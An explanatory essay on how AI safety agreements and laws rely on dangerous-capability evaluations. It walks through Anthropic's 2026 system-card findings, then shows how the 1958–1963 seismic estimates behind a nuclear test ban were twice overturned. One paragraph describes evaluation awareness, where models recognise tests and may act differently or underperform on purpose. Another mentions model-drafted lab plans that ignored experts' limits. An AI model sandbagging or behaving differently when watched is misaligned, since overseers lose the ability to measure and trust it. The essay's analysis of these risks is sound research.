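# What happens to safety agreements when the measurement science beneath them is overturned

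## Capability evaluations and the agreements that rest on them

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety agreements are shared or public commitments to limit the dangers of the most capable AI models. They include laws, companies' pledges about their own conduct, and proposed treaties. Most rely in some way on dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping a person make a biological weapon.

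Developers began to base published safety policies on capability evaluations around 2023, and have often replaced and rescored the evaluations since. Parties to an agreement that relies on these tests therefore have to allow for revision, meaning a change in the accepted estimate or method. Arms control negotiators faced the same difficulty. In 1958, scientists from East and West agreed on how well seismic stations could detect violations of a ban on nuclear tests. New data overturned their estimates within months, and later data overturned the new estimates in the other direction.

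### One evaluation from start to finish

On September 1, 2026, the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, for vetted users. Developers usually release a new model with a system card, a long document that describes the model's tests and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for this release compares the test results with the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a public commitment to test models for catastrophic risks and take precautions that match.

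The evaluation begins with an imagined harm, and Anthropic describes two for chemical and biological weapons. A model has "CB-1" capabilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a known kind of weapon and use it. It has "CB-2" capabilities if it can replace one of the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon.

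Testing for CB-1 directly would mean letting novices build a weapon, so evaluators measure a proxy instead. Anthropic used three automated tests as proxies. The first consists of two long virology tasks in which the model has to plan the acquisition of a pathogen from beginning to end. The second is a multiple-choice test of virology knowledge that includes images. In the third, the model designs DNA fragments that would assemble into a dangerous virus while evading the screening that DNA manufacturers apply to orders.

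A model may score low on such a test because it lacks the ability, because it refused to help, or because of poor elicitation, meaning that the testers failed to bring out its best performance. For several of the CB-1 scores, Anthropic tested an earlier "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacked the safeguards that make the released version refuse harmful requests. Even that version occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks, though Anthropic believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions. The company also concedes that getting the most scientific help out of a model remains "challenging and error-prone", even for expert researchers who know the tools well. A score is therefore best read as what the testers managed to get from the model, and a better-equipped user might get more.

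Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 threshold Anthropic had set for notable capability. On the virology knowledge test it scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221. It did much worse at designing DNA, meeting all five grading criteria for one pathogen out of ten. Even Anthropic's "low concern" level requires all ten.

The next step is to compare the scores with a threshold, the measured value at which an agreement's duty begins or its prohibition applies. Anthropic's threshold, however, is the verbal description of CB-1, and the 0.80 mark is only an indicator. Somebody has to decide whether 0.81 and 0.87 on two planning tasks amount to significant help with a weapon. Anthropic concluded that the model's capabilities "may cross the CB-1 threshold", acknowledged that it could not say so with full confidence, and chose to treat the model as if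 it had crossed.

Because of that choice, Anthropic applied the protections that its policy requires for CB-1: classifiers that screen conversations in real time, controls on who may have exemptions, rewards for people who report ways around the safeguards, rapid responses when someone finds one, and security against theft of the model's weights (its numerical parameters).

Anthropic reached the opposite conclusion on CB-2, where the automated scores counted for less. The biotechnology firm Dyno Therapeutics supplied two tests built on unpublished data. In one, Mythos 5.1 had to use a set of RNA sequences with measured scores to predict how other sequences would perform, and then design better ones. Dyno had given the same problem to 57 people from the top of the US job market in machine learning for biology. The model beat the 75th percentile of this group at both prediction and design,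 and one of its eight attempts beat the group's best score at prediction. In the other test, the model had to predict which modified shells of a harmless virus would assemble properly, and it again passed Anthropic's threshold.

Anthropic nevertheless determined that Mythos 5.1 does not cross the CB-2 threshold, mainly because of what human experts observed when they worked with it. The experts reported that it seldom produced new ideas, showed poor strategic judgment, sometimes misrepresented the conclusions of published work, and drew up laboratory plans that ignored the limits they had given it. Their ratings also suggest how coarse expert assessment is. On a scale from 0 to 4, the biologists gave the model's help a median rating of 2. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, or about 3 on the scale, and another gave it 0.

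MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, draws attention to this dependence on human-run evaluations. The negative finding on CB-2 has also become harder to make. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the preceding model, Mythos 5, described it as a much less clear judgment than before. Mythos 5.2 followed in November with somewhat higher scores and the same result. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but objected that Anthropic had not stated what number would have changed it. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the company gathers a great deal of data and then makes an intuitive call.

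Anthropic's finding that neither Mythos 5 nor Mythos 5.1 had crossed the CB-2 threshold has meaning even without a stated number. As a precaution, the company still restricted both models more tightly in biology than its weaker models. But without a number, outsiders have little basis for checking whether the company kept its commitment.

### Where a result triggers a duty

Under a company framework such as Anthropic's, the duty begins when the company determines that a model has crossed a threshold. No score triggers it automatically, and no outsider has to agree. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the September card, describes Anthropic as having only "soft committed" to particular responses. The company can also change the thresholds, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes to two of them since the previous report, one for automated AI research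 and one for novel weapons. According to *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of an earlier system card, the policy version Anthropic adopted in February 2026 had already shifted weight from yes-or-no thresholds toward overall risk assessments.

The threshold for automated AI research comes closest to being numerical. Anthropic's policy applies it if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI dramatically accelerates AI progress. In practice, the company looks for a sustained doubling in the pace of progress that it can attribute to AI. It no longer runs its older automated tests in this area, because recent models have beaten the best human results on many of them. It relies instead on its staff's experience and on internal measures that it has largely redacted.

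Outsiders have questioned these substitutes. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed the corresponding part of Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its finding. Among other things, it thought that a survey of how staff used the model provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's later *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* put the acceleration at about 1.9 times, and potentially as high as 3, according to Mowshowitz. In November Anthropic again found that the threshold had not been crossed, and Mowshowitz disputed the decision. The criterion was 2, so a correction of about five percent to the central estimate would be enough to change the answer.

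The broadest voluntary agreement is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies accepted at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Each company agreed to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, and to assess whether its models had breached them. If mitigations cannot keep the risks below the thresholds, the company is not to develop or deploy the model at all. In principle, this makes a prohibition depend on a measurement, but each company sets its own thresholds, which need not be capability scores, and the commitments include no common test or penalty.

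The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a stronger legal basis, since developers can voluntarily use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and passing that threshold triggers the duty to evaluate. The developer's own framework determines what follows from the evaluation. Each signatory defines measurable tiers of risk in terms of capabilities, sets criteria for which risks are acceptable, adds a safety margin, and goes ahead with a model only if the risks meet the criteria. The code does not set the score at which a risk becomes unacceptable.

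The Mythos 5.1 card reports a result that fell within a risk tier but triggered nothing. The result concerned harmful manipulation, one of the risks that the code singles out. In a simulated influence campaign, the helpful-only version of the model scored within the range that Anthropic associates with the second tier of that risk. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because models had nearly saturated the test and because its targets were simulated people. Both are sensible reasons to distrust a test, but a developer is free to look for such reasons after it has seen the score.

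In the United States, the duties come from the states. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The heavier duties fall on large developers, which also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Compute and revenue therefore determine which companies come under the law. Capability results matter in the framework that a large developer must publish, according to the archived statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it applies mitigations based on the results. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people,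 or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

The statute sets no score at which a developer must withhold a model. But it requires the developer to follow its own framework, so a threshold the company sets for itself there becomes legally binding. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results before or when it deploys a new model.

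Several of the statute's provisions matter when a test turns out to be wrong. The developer must review its framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version with a justification. The ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which would presumably protect a developer that had relied on a test before it was discredited. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer in light of new science. That review does not cover the capability thresholds, which the companies still set.

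New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, closely follows California's law after amendments. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes the final version as covering the same models as California's law, whereas the original had also required more than $100 million in computing costs. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that New York now uses the same $500 million revenue test to decide which developers count as large, and that the maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that a large developer must publish a framework describing how it handles thresholds for catastrophic risk. Here too, the developer's own framework, rather than a score in the statute, links a test result to a precaution.

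Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on July 6, 2026. It goes further than the other two laws by requiring large developers to hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists the more familiar duties, which are a framework that the developer updates annually, transparency reports before deployment, summaries of risk assessments and reports of safety incidents. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). An audit of compliance can establish that a company ran the tests it promised and acted on the results, but a company could pass even if those tests are a poor proxy for the danger.

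### How the science beneath an agreement can fail

An instrument may be miscalibrated and read too high or too low. When Anthropic updated its virology knowledge test for newer models, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, reversing their order. Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful, and no duty depended on them. But a law covering models that score above 0.57 would have applied only to Opus 5 under the old version and only to Mythos 5 under the new one.

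False alarms may be more or less common than the parties thought, which changes how burdensome an agreement is even if the evaluation still detects every real danger. A filter on users' requests illustrates this, although it is a safeguard and not a capability evaluation. Anthropic explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that it deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company cut the blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false positives. Under a treaty, a false alarm might lead to an accusation against another government or a demand to inspect its laboratories.

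Someone may also find a way to evade the test. An AI model could do so itself if it recognises that it is being tested (researchers call this evaluation awareness) and behaves differently as a result. In a November 2026 study in METR's *Notes*, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor used AI agents to examine 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap. Recognising a test is only a precondition for evading it, and Anthropic's internal monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no instances of deliberate underperformance.

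Finally, a test may not measure what its users thought it measured. Anthropic intends to retire the DNA-design test because the company increasingly doubts that a good score means the DNA would work in a living cell. The automatic grading can pass designs that would never yield a functioning virus and reject approaches that might succeed. Recalibration cannot fix this, so somebody has to write a new test, and the old scores cannot simply be converted into new ones.

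### The problem for negotiators

Existing agreements on AI can withstand such failures fairly easily because they leave so much to the developer. A company that loses confidence in a test can drop it, explain why and rely on other evidence without anyone else's consent. But this also means that the duty is only as firm as the company's judgment. Rival governments, or companies that distrust one another, would want a stricter agreement, based on a result that all of them accept and none can reinterpret alone. Yet the more tightly an agreement ties a duty to a measurement, the more a revision can upset it. If new data make the danger look smaller, the party under restraint will feel that it gave up something for nothing, while data that make the danger look larger, or cheating easier, will lead the other side to conclude that it settled for too little.

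There are four main views of what negotiators should do about this. The first is to limit only what existing instruments can measure reliably and leave the rest for later, as the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain did with the partial test ban of 1963. The second is to sign early and include a procedure for revising the agreement's limits as the science changes. The ozone treaty is the usual model for this. The third, more cautious view is to choose rules that still give tolerable results when the estimates are badly wrong, as scientists tried to do with catch limits for whales. The fourth is to limit something easier to measure than capability, such as the amount of computation used to train a model.

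## The seismic estimates of 1958 and how they were overturned twice

The partial test ban of 1963 left out underground explosions because the three governments could not agree on how to police them. The pessimistic seismic estimate that hindered agreement turned out to be less accurate than the optimistic one it had replaced.

### How seismologists detect and identify an explosion

A nuclear explosion in the air produces a pressure wave, a radio pulse and a cloud of radioactive debris, any of which can be detected from far away. A bomb that explodes deep enough underground sends out only seismic waves. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996; CTBT stands for comprehensive test ban treaty) divides the monitoring of such explosions into four steps: detecting a signal, locating the event, identifying it as an earthquake or an explosion, and estimating an explosion's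 yield, which is the energy it released in kilotons (kt) of TNT.

The fastest seismic waves are P-waves, which travel through the Earth's deep interior as pulses of compression, like sound in air. S-waves also pass through the interior, but more slowly, and shake the rock from side to side. Surface waves spread along the ground and oscillate about once every twenty seconds, compared with about once a second for P-waves. Before 1963, the scientists advising on a test ban tried to identify explosions almost entirely from P-waves.

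A station detects an event when the event's waves stand out from the background noise of storms, traffic and industry. Analysts then compare the arrival times at several stations to find the source. They have to work out which signals came from the same event, because about ten earthquakes a day produce waves as large as those of a small nuclear explosion. The size of the waves, corrected for distance, gives the event's magnitude. The scale is logarithmic, so one unit of magnitude means a tenfold difference in the size of the waves.

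Correcting for distance is difficult because a layer of the upper mantle slows P-waves and spreads them thinly over stations between about 1,000 and 2,000 km from the source. Stations in this "shadow zone" may miss an event that more distant stations record clearly.

The hardest step was identifying an event as an earthquake or an explosion, and in 1958 the experts accepted only one method. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, so the first P-wave should move the ground upward at every station. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other, squeezing the rock in two of the four quadrants around the source and stretching it in the other two. The ground should therefore move downward first at stations in the stretched quadrants. One clear downward "first motion" rules out an explosion, but an event that moves the ground upward at every station could still be an earthquake,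 since the stations may all lie in the squeezed quadrants.

First motion could thus show that an event was an earthquake, but it could not prove that one was an explosion. An event that the stations could not identify as an earthquake remained "unidentified", and only an on-site inspection, a visit by foreign or international inspectors to the place where it happened, could resolve the question. The number of unidentified events each year was in effect the system's false-alarm rate, and it determined how many inspections a country might have to accept.

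Seismologists knew of other ways to tell explosions from earthquakes, but none that they could rely on. A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe reviewed them that spring, and *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* (Lay, 1958) notified the members of the US National Security Council of the panel's report. A source tens of kilometres deep cannot be an explosion, but most earthquakes are too shallow to be identified this way. Most earthquakes produce large S-waves and most explosions do not, but there were exceptions among both. The panel's Air Force contributors doubted that even first motion would be much use at long range for explosions below 5 kt, because background noise would hide the start of the wave.

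### A forecast from one explosion

The panel had seismic records from only one contained nuclear explosion. On September 19, 1957, the United States had set off Rainier, a 1.7-kt device, in volcanic tuff at the Nevada Test Site. The device lay 800 feet from the nearest ground surface, and all its radioactive products stayed underground. According to the report that Lay distributed, about 1 percent of the energy went into seismic waves, which registered a few hundred miles away as a magnitude 4.2 earthquake. Most observers two and a half miles from the shot felt nothing.

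Even the distance at which instruments could detect Rainier was in dispute. The US Atomic Energy Commission first announced a maximum of 250 miles (about 400 km), then raised it to 3,700 km after an outcry from scientists, based on a record from Alaska. Richards and Zavales point out that the Alaskan instrument had registered many signals of similar size within the same 24 hours. Anyone who did not already know about Rainier would have had trouble picking it out.

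To forecast the number of false alarms, the panel's contributors needed three quantities: the strength of the signal from an explosion of a given yield, the number of earthquakes that produce signals of that strength, and the share of those earthquakes that seismologists could identify. They estimated that the Soviet Union and China had 2,100 earthquakes a year equivalent to explosions of 1 to 5 kt. They thought seismologists could identify about 85 percent of these with 43 improved seismic stations in the two countries, which left about 300 events a year to inspect. If inspectors visited only events equivalent to 5 kt or more, they would have about 35 a year to inspect.

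The estimate of signal strength was the weakest of the three. The panel had data from only one nuclear explosion, Rainier, so it borrowed a scaling rule from quarry blasts, in which wave size grew as the 1.2 power of the energy. Theory suggested that wave size should grow as the square root of the energy. A 5 kt explosion would produce waves about 3.7 times as large as Rainier's under the quarry rule, but only 1.7 times as large under the square-root rule. Because small earthquakes greatly outnumber large ones, assuming a stronger signal from a 5 kt explosion reduces the number of earthquakes that could be confused with it.

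Bethe and Harold Brown, a physicist at the Livermore weapons laboratory, acknowledged in an appendix that the quarry rule could not hold indefinitely, because at about 100 kt it would imply that all of the bomb's energy became seismic waves. They wrote that experiments were urgently needed, preferably with nuclear explosives. Officials circulated the report to only a handful of agencies, so few people outside the government could have known how tentative the forecast was.

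### The estimate agreed at Geneva

The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from July 1 to August 21, 1958, to study how to detect violations of a test ban. Herbert Scoville of the Central Intelligence Agency, who had served on Bethe's panel, wrote that the Soviet scientists consistently drew on simplified theories that made detection look easy, while the Americans relied on statistics from experiments. The Soviet Nobel laureate Semenov amused the Western side by suggesting that the experimental evidence must be faulty because it conflicted with his theories. In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, Scoville adds that the Rainier data gradually persuaded the Soviet delegation that telling explosions from earthquakes was difficult.

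The two sides then agreed that, to identify 90 percent of earthquakes, the network would need at least five stations placed so that each received a signal strong enough to show the direction of first motion. This made it possible to calculate the number of stations needed for any chosen yield. Brown and Richard Latter, of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force, calculated that identifying 90 percent of events of 1 kt and above would take about 650 stations worldwide. The Soviet delegation had proposed 100 to 110.

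To reach a number of posts that both sides could accept, the Western delegation suggested designing the network for yields of 5 kt and above. This would take 160 to 170 land posts by Western criteria and 130 by Soviet criteria. Shortly before the conference ended, the Soviet scientists accepted the Western number. Richards and Zavales credit the compromise to William Penney, the head of the British delegation. Each land post would have an array of about ten seismometers, and about ten ships would monitor for tests in the air and at sea.

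The experts expected this network to identify at least 90 percent of events equivalent to 5 kt or more, and to locate them to within about five miles. The Soviet estimate of the unidentified tenth was 20 events a year worldwide, and the American estimate was 100. At 1 kt, the experts expected the network to identify only a small percentage of events. The Western delegates thought that existing seismic stations could identify 90 percent of events at 20 kt and above, half at 5 kt and above, and 5 percent at 1 kt and above.

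### What Hardtack II changed

In October 1958 the United States carried out Hardtack II, a series of nuclear tests in Nevada. According to the Defense Nuclear Agency, it was the last U.S. series before a moratorium on testing. Eight of the explosions were underground, but only Logan (5 kt) and Blanca (19 kt) produced enough seismic data to check the Geneva estimates.

The results reached senior officials on December 30. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records the meeting and reproduces a report by the President's Science Advisory Committee. The peak strength of the seismic waves was only about 60 percent of what Rainier had led scientists to expect. Beyond 2,000 km, the first motion was also a smaller part of the signal than they had assumed. Both differences made the direction of first motion harder to read. A working group of seismologists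 concluded that the Geneva experts' statements about 5 kt "apply more nearly to about 20 KT".

American seismologists also re-examined the Rainier data. They decided that the seven best stations near the explosion had given unusually high readings, and cut its magnitude from 4.25 to 4.06. Because the scale is logarithmic, the 0.19 difference means waves about 65 percent as large, which agrees well with the weaker signals from Logan and Blanca. The seismologists gave both magnitudes an uncertainty of 0.4 either way, more than twice the size of the correction.

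So modest a correction quadrupled the identification limit partly because the seismologists also tightened their criterion. They had assumed that first motion was readable if it was twice as large as the background noise, and now thought it had to be three times as large. A signal at 60 percent of the expected strength, with a requirement one and a half times as strict, has only 40 percent of its former margin. If the waves grow in proportion to yield, an explosion would have to be two and a half times as large to restore that margin, which raises the limit from 5 kt to 12 or 13 kt. The weaker first motion at long distances could account for much of the remaining increase.

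Carl Romney, a seismologist with the US Air Force, reported in *Amplitudes of Seismic Body Waves from Underground Nuclear Explosions* (1959) that the waves from Nevada appeared to grow in proportion to yield. *A seismic scaling law for underground explosions* (Latter, Martinelli and Teller, 1959) offered a simple physical model to explain this. This work overturned the quarry rule and meant that the signal from a 5 kt explosion was weaker than the Bethe panel had assumed, so more earthquakes could be confused with it.

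James Fisk, who had led the American scientists at Geneva, told the December meeting that the new data hardly changed the ability to detect underground explosions. The significant change was that many more of the detected events would go unidentified. The proposed network of 170 posts could now identify 90 percent of events only from about 20 kt upward. A few months earlier, Western scientists had thought existing stations could do at least as well.

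In early 1959 Romney told the US Congress that seismologists would be unable to distinguish 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year worldwide from 5 kt explosions, about thirty times the 20 to 100 that the Geneva experts had expected. Between 100 and 500 of the earthquakes in his estimate would occur in the Soviet Union and China, compared with the Bethe panel's figure of 35 for a somewhat different network. American diplomats had already told the Soviet delegation that there might be ten to fifteen times as many earthquakes equivalent to a given yield as the experts had believed. The remaining factor of two or three presumably reflects the larger share of earthquakes that would go unidentified.

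The new evidence was better than the old but still limited. Fewer than thirty of the stations that recorded Logan and Blanca were calibrated well enough to measure magnitude. Some lay in the shadow zone, and Soviet scientists objected that weak readings there pulled the average down. Fisk had warned in December that further tests might move the calculations in either direction.

### Hiding an explosion in a cavity

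While officials were absorbing these results, the physicist Albert Latter of RAND proposed a way to evade the network. A "tamped" explosion, one packed tightly into rock, uses much of its energy to melt and crush the surrounding rock, which produces large seismic waves. The National Academies' *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) explains that in a big enough cavity, the energy goes mainly into raising the pressure of the gas inside. The walls flex and spring back without permanent damage, and the seismic waves are much smaller. Latter calculated that this effect, called decoupling, could weaken the seismic signal by a factor of as much as 300.

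If the size of the waves is proportional to yield, a factor of 300 would make a decoupled explosion of 300 kt look like a tamped one of 1 kt, which is below the Geneva system's limit of 5 kt. The network could detect a signal that small but could seldom identify its source. A 300 kt explosion would need an enormous cavity, but the network's designers had made no allowance for this kind of evasion.

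In the spring of 1958, Brown and Bethe had already suggested in the appendix to the Bethe panel's report that a large chamber, perhaps in a salt dome, might cut the energy reaching distant stations by a factor of ten, so that a 5 kt explosion would look like 0.5 kt. The physicist Edward Teller, an opponent of a test ban, complained unfairly that the panel had ignored deliberate evasion, although the appendix had described this method. But according to critics of the Geneva conference, the experts there never discussed evasion.

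The White House science adviser, James Killian, asked a panel under Lloyd Berkner to look into both problems. Berkner (1959) reported in *Memorandum From Berkner to Killian* that a specially designed shot chamber was the most promising method of concealment the panel had reviewed. The panel expected a smaller effect than Latter did. It thought decoupling could probably reduce the apparent yield tenfold, depending on the rock.

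The Berkner panel proposed better instruments to detect the weaker signals. Adding up the records of an array of seismometers improves the signal-to-noise ratio by roughly the square root of their number, because the noise differs from one seismometer to the next while the signal reaches them all together. Going from 10 to 100 seismometers at each post would improve the ratio about threefold, enough to restore most of the capability the network was thought to have before Hardtack II. The panel also recommended unmanned stations 170 km apart in earthquake zones, and expected them to identify 98 percent of 1 kt events. Frank Press, a seismologist in the American delegation, remarked that RAND researchers had shown how to bring the limit back from 20 kt to about 5 kt, and had also found how to hide explosions in cavities (Press, in *Scientific Aspects of the Nuclear Test Ban*).

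The first experiments on decoupling used conventional explosives. In Project Cowboy, scientists set off charges of 20 to 2,000 pounds in a salt mine near Winnfield, Louisiana. They fired some in two spherical cavities, 12 and 30 feet across and about 800 feet down, and others tamped in the salt for comparison. *Use of Large Cavities to Reduce Seismic Waves from Underground Explosions* reports eight cavity shots and nine tamped ones. The cavity shots produced much weaker waves, which confirmed the principle. RAND stated in *Concealment of Underground Explosions* that the effect faded only gradually when a charge was too large for its cavity. It concluded that a 20 kt bomb could go off undetected in a cavity no larger than some that already existed.

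The size of the effect was less certain. RAND still considered 300 the best estimate, while Richards and Zavales write that Cowboy indicated a lower factor. The disagreement is at least partly about what to compare. RAND's figure compares an explosion in a salt cavity with a tamped explosion in Nevada tuff. The University of California Radiation Laboratory's *Project Cowboy* compares cavity shots with tamped shots of the same size in the same mine, and gives 132 as the factor that Latter's theory predicted. The ratio of 300 to 132 is close to the factor of about 2.5 by which American scientists then believed that tamped explosions in salt were weaker than those in tuff. A nuclear test in 1961 showed that this belief was wrong.

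Digging the cavity was also a serious obstacle. Press estimated that a hole for a 5 kt explosion would cost $5 million to $20 million and take about two years, and thought the work might be hard to hide from intelligence agencies. In 1962 the United States planned a cavity for a test of only 100 tons that would cost $3.2 million and take a year. By 1965 it had spent more than that without starting to build the cavity. The USGS's *Seismic measurements of explosions in the Tatum Salt Dome, Mississippi* (1967) describes the easier method the government later used in Project Sterling, which reused the cavity left by an earlier nuclear explosion, Salmon.

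Richards and Zavales judge that decoupling is much less effective and feasible than people thought in 1963. But the size of the effect remains poorly measured. In 2012 the National Academies still described the data from decoupled nuclear explosions as very sparse.

### The second reversal

The pessimistic estimates of 1959 led the US government to spend heavily on seismology. Federal support for basic research in the field had been about $0.7 million a year. The Berkner panel recommended about $18 million, and the government provided it. Most of the work took place under Project Vela, a Defense Department program that included a worldwide network of about 125 stations with standard instruments.

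By 1962, Vela researchers had found that the Soviet Union had fewer earthquakes than previously estimated. The earlier estimates, extrapolated from the records of just two years, 1932 and 1936, were 100 shallow earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.75 and 600 above magnitude 4. More recent and better records reduced these to about 40 and 170. Detection also improved with the filtering of signals from large arrays and the use of seismometers in deep boreholes, which proved five to ten times as sensitive as those at the surface. In August 1962 the American government expected only 10 to 15 unidentified events of magnitude 4.75 or more in the Soviet Union each year.

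Explosions in loose alluvium were harder to detect seismically because their signals were only a seventh as large as those in tuff, though they would probably leave a visible crater. Scientists also expected a weak signal from Gnome, a 3 kt explosion in salt in New Mexico in December 1961. Instead, it was significantly stronger than that of Logan, a larger explosion in tuff, and stations as far away as Japan and Sweden recorded it. But the seismic waves had travelled through the crust at unexpected speeds, and analysts calculated a source depth of about 130 km, when the real depth was about 350 metres. Under the rules proposed at the time, they would have classified the nuclear explosion as an earthquake.

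First motion also proved a poor test. P-waves often emerge from the background noise as a slowly growing wobble, so an analyst cannot tell whether the ground first moved up or down. Better instruments alone would not have made the test dependable.

A comparison between different kinds of waves replaced it. In the early 1960s several seismologists noticed that underground explosions produce weak surface waves for the size of their P-waves. In 1963 Brune and colleagues compared more than 100 earthquakes with 35 explosions. When the short-period waves were equally large, most earthquakes had surface waves five to ten times as large as the largest from any explosion. A later test in the Aleutian Islands had a surface-wave magnitude of 3.9, whereas an earthquake with P-waves of the same size would have had one of about 6.1.

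In hindsight, the Rainier records had contained a hint of this. The Bethe panel's report mentioned that instruments had picked up long-period surface waves from Wigwam, an underwater explosion, but not from Rainier. The panel thought these waves might help detect small tests, and so hoped future tests would produce them. It did not consider that their absence might distinguish an explosion. By about 1960 Press and others at Caltech were studying long waves as a possible "diagnostic feature", but the results came too late for the negotiations.

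By 1971, a study of Nevada earthquakes and explosions had shown that the method worked below magnitude 4. At equal body-wave magnitude, the earthquakes' surface-wave magnitudes averaged 0.8 higher than the explosions', which means their surface waves were more than six times as large. Sykes, Evernden and Cifuentes found in 1983 that depth or a location far out at sea was enough to identify 90 percent of events of magnitude 4.5 and above as earthquakes. Comparing the waves classified all the rest.

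Romney had estimated that seismologists would be unable to distinguish 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China from a 5 kt explosion. Richards and Zavales conclude that the number was approximately zero. Romney misjudged several separate quantities, and each error made monitoring look harder. He assumed about 20,000 earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or greater worldwide, but the later figure is about 7,500. He thought the dense Geneva network could reliably detect events only down to magnitude 4 to 4.5, while later seismologists expected a sparser network to reach 3 to 3.5. He also underestimated the magnitude that an explosion of a given yield would produce.

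### What magnitude 4.75 meant

The last of these errors matters most for anyone who wants to write a number into a treaty. Governments care about yield, but seismologists measure magnitude, so magnitude serves as a proxy. In February 1960 the United States proposed to ban underground tests above magnitude 4.75. Its experts apparently converted magnitude to yield with the formula

m = 3.9 + (2/3) log Y,

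where m is the magnitude, Y the yield in kilotons, and the logarithm is to base 10. For m = 4.75, log Y is 0.85 divided by 2/3, or 1.275, and the yield is about 19 kt.

In 1981, with many more Nevada explosions to draw on, the seismologist J. Murphy gave the formula for typical tests in wet tuff there as

m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y.

Log Y is now 0.83 divided by 0.81, so the yield is about 10 kt. The limit on the American side would have been about half what the American experts believed.

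For the Balapan area of Semipalatinsk, which became the main Soviet test site, Ringdal, Marshall and Alewine reported in 1992 that

m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y.

Here log Y is 0.30 divided by 0.75, or 0.4, and the yield is only 2.5 kt. Both sides had understood the limit as 19 or 20 kt, but in practice it would have allowed the United States explosions four times as large as those it allowed the Soviet Union.

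The formulas differ because magnitude depends on more than yield. Some rocks convert more of an explosion's energy into seismic waves than others, and some regions of the Earth weaken the waves more. Gnome gave American scientists their first clear indication of this, but Soviet scientists had reported something similar in March 1960, after setting off 660 tons of TNT in Kirgizia. They said it produced waves as strong as those a 5 kt nuclear explosion would produce under Rainier's conditions. Latter refused to accept the statement without confirming details, but Richards and Zavales consider it about right.

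The early formulas were unstable even for Nevada alone. Romney's *Amplitudes of Seismic Body Waves from Underground Nuclear Explosions* had given the relation as M = 3.65 + log Y, by which magnitude 4.75 corresponds to about 13 kt. The formula behind the 19 kt figure came only about a year later, and the United States had set off no nuclear explosions in between.

An error in the formula also distorts the count of false alarms. The 1960 formula gives a 5 kt explosion a magnitude of about 4.4, while the Semipalatinsk formula gives it almost 5. By Vela's revised earthquake counts, about 85 shallow Soviet earthquakes a year would reach the lower magnitude, but only about 25 would reach the higher one. Correcting the formula would thus rule out more than two-thirds of the earthquakes that might be mistaken for a 5 kt explosion before seismologists examined any records.

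### The successive estimates

The table shows the main revisions, mostly with figures from Richards and Zavales. The last column sorts the revisions into the same four kinds of failure that affect AI evaluations.

| Date | Estimate | Evidence behind it | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1958 | About 35 unidentified events a year of 5 kt or more in the Soviet Union and China | Rainier, quarry blasts and earthquake statistics | Starting estimate |
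| August 1958 | 90% of events of 5 kt or more identified; 20 to 100 unidentified a year worldwide | Rainier and the Geneva network design | Starting estimate |
| December 1958 | 90% identification only from about 20 kt; Rainier's magnitude cut from 4.25 to 4.06 | Logan and Blanca | Miscalibration |
| Early 1959 | 700 to 3,000 unidentified events a year worldwide, 100 to 500 of them in the Soviet Union and China | Romney's analysis of Hardtack II | More false alarms |
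| Early 1959 | Signal weaker by a factor of up to 300 (Latter) or about 10 (Berkner panel) | Theory of explosions in cavities, which Cowboy supported in 1960 | Evasion |
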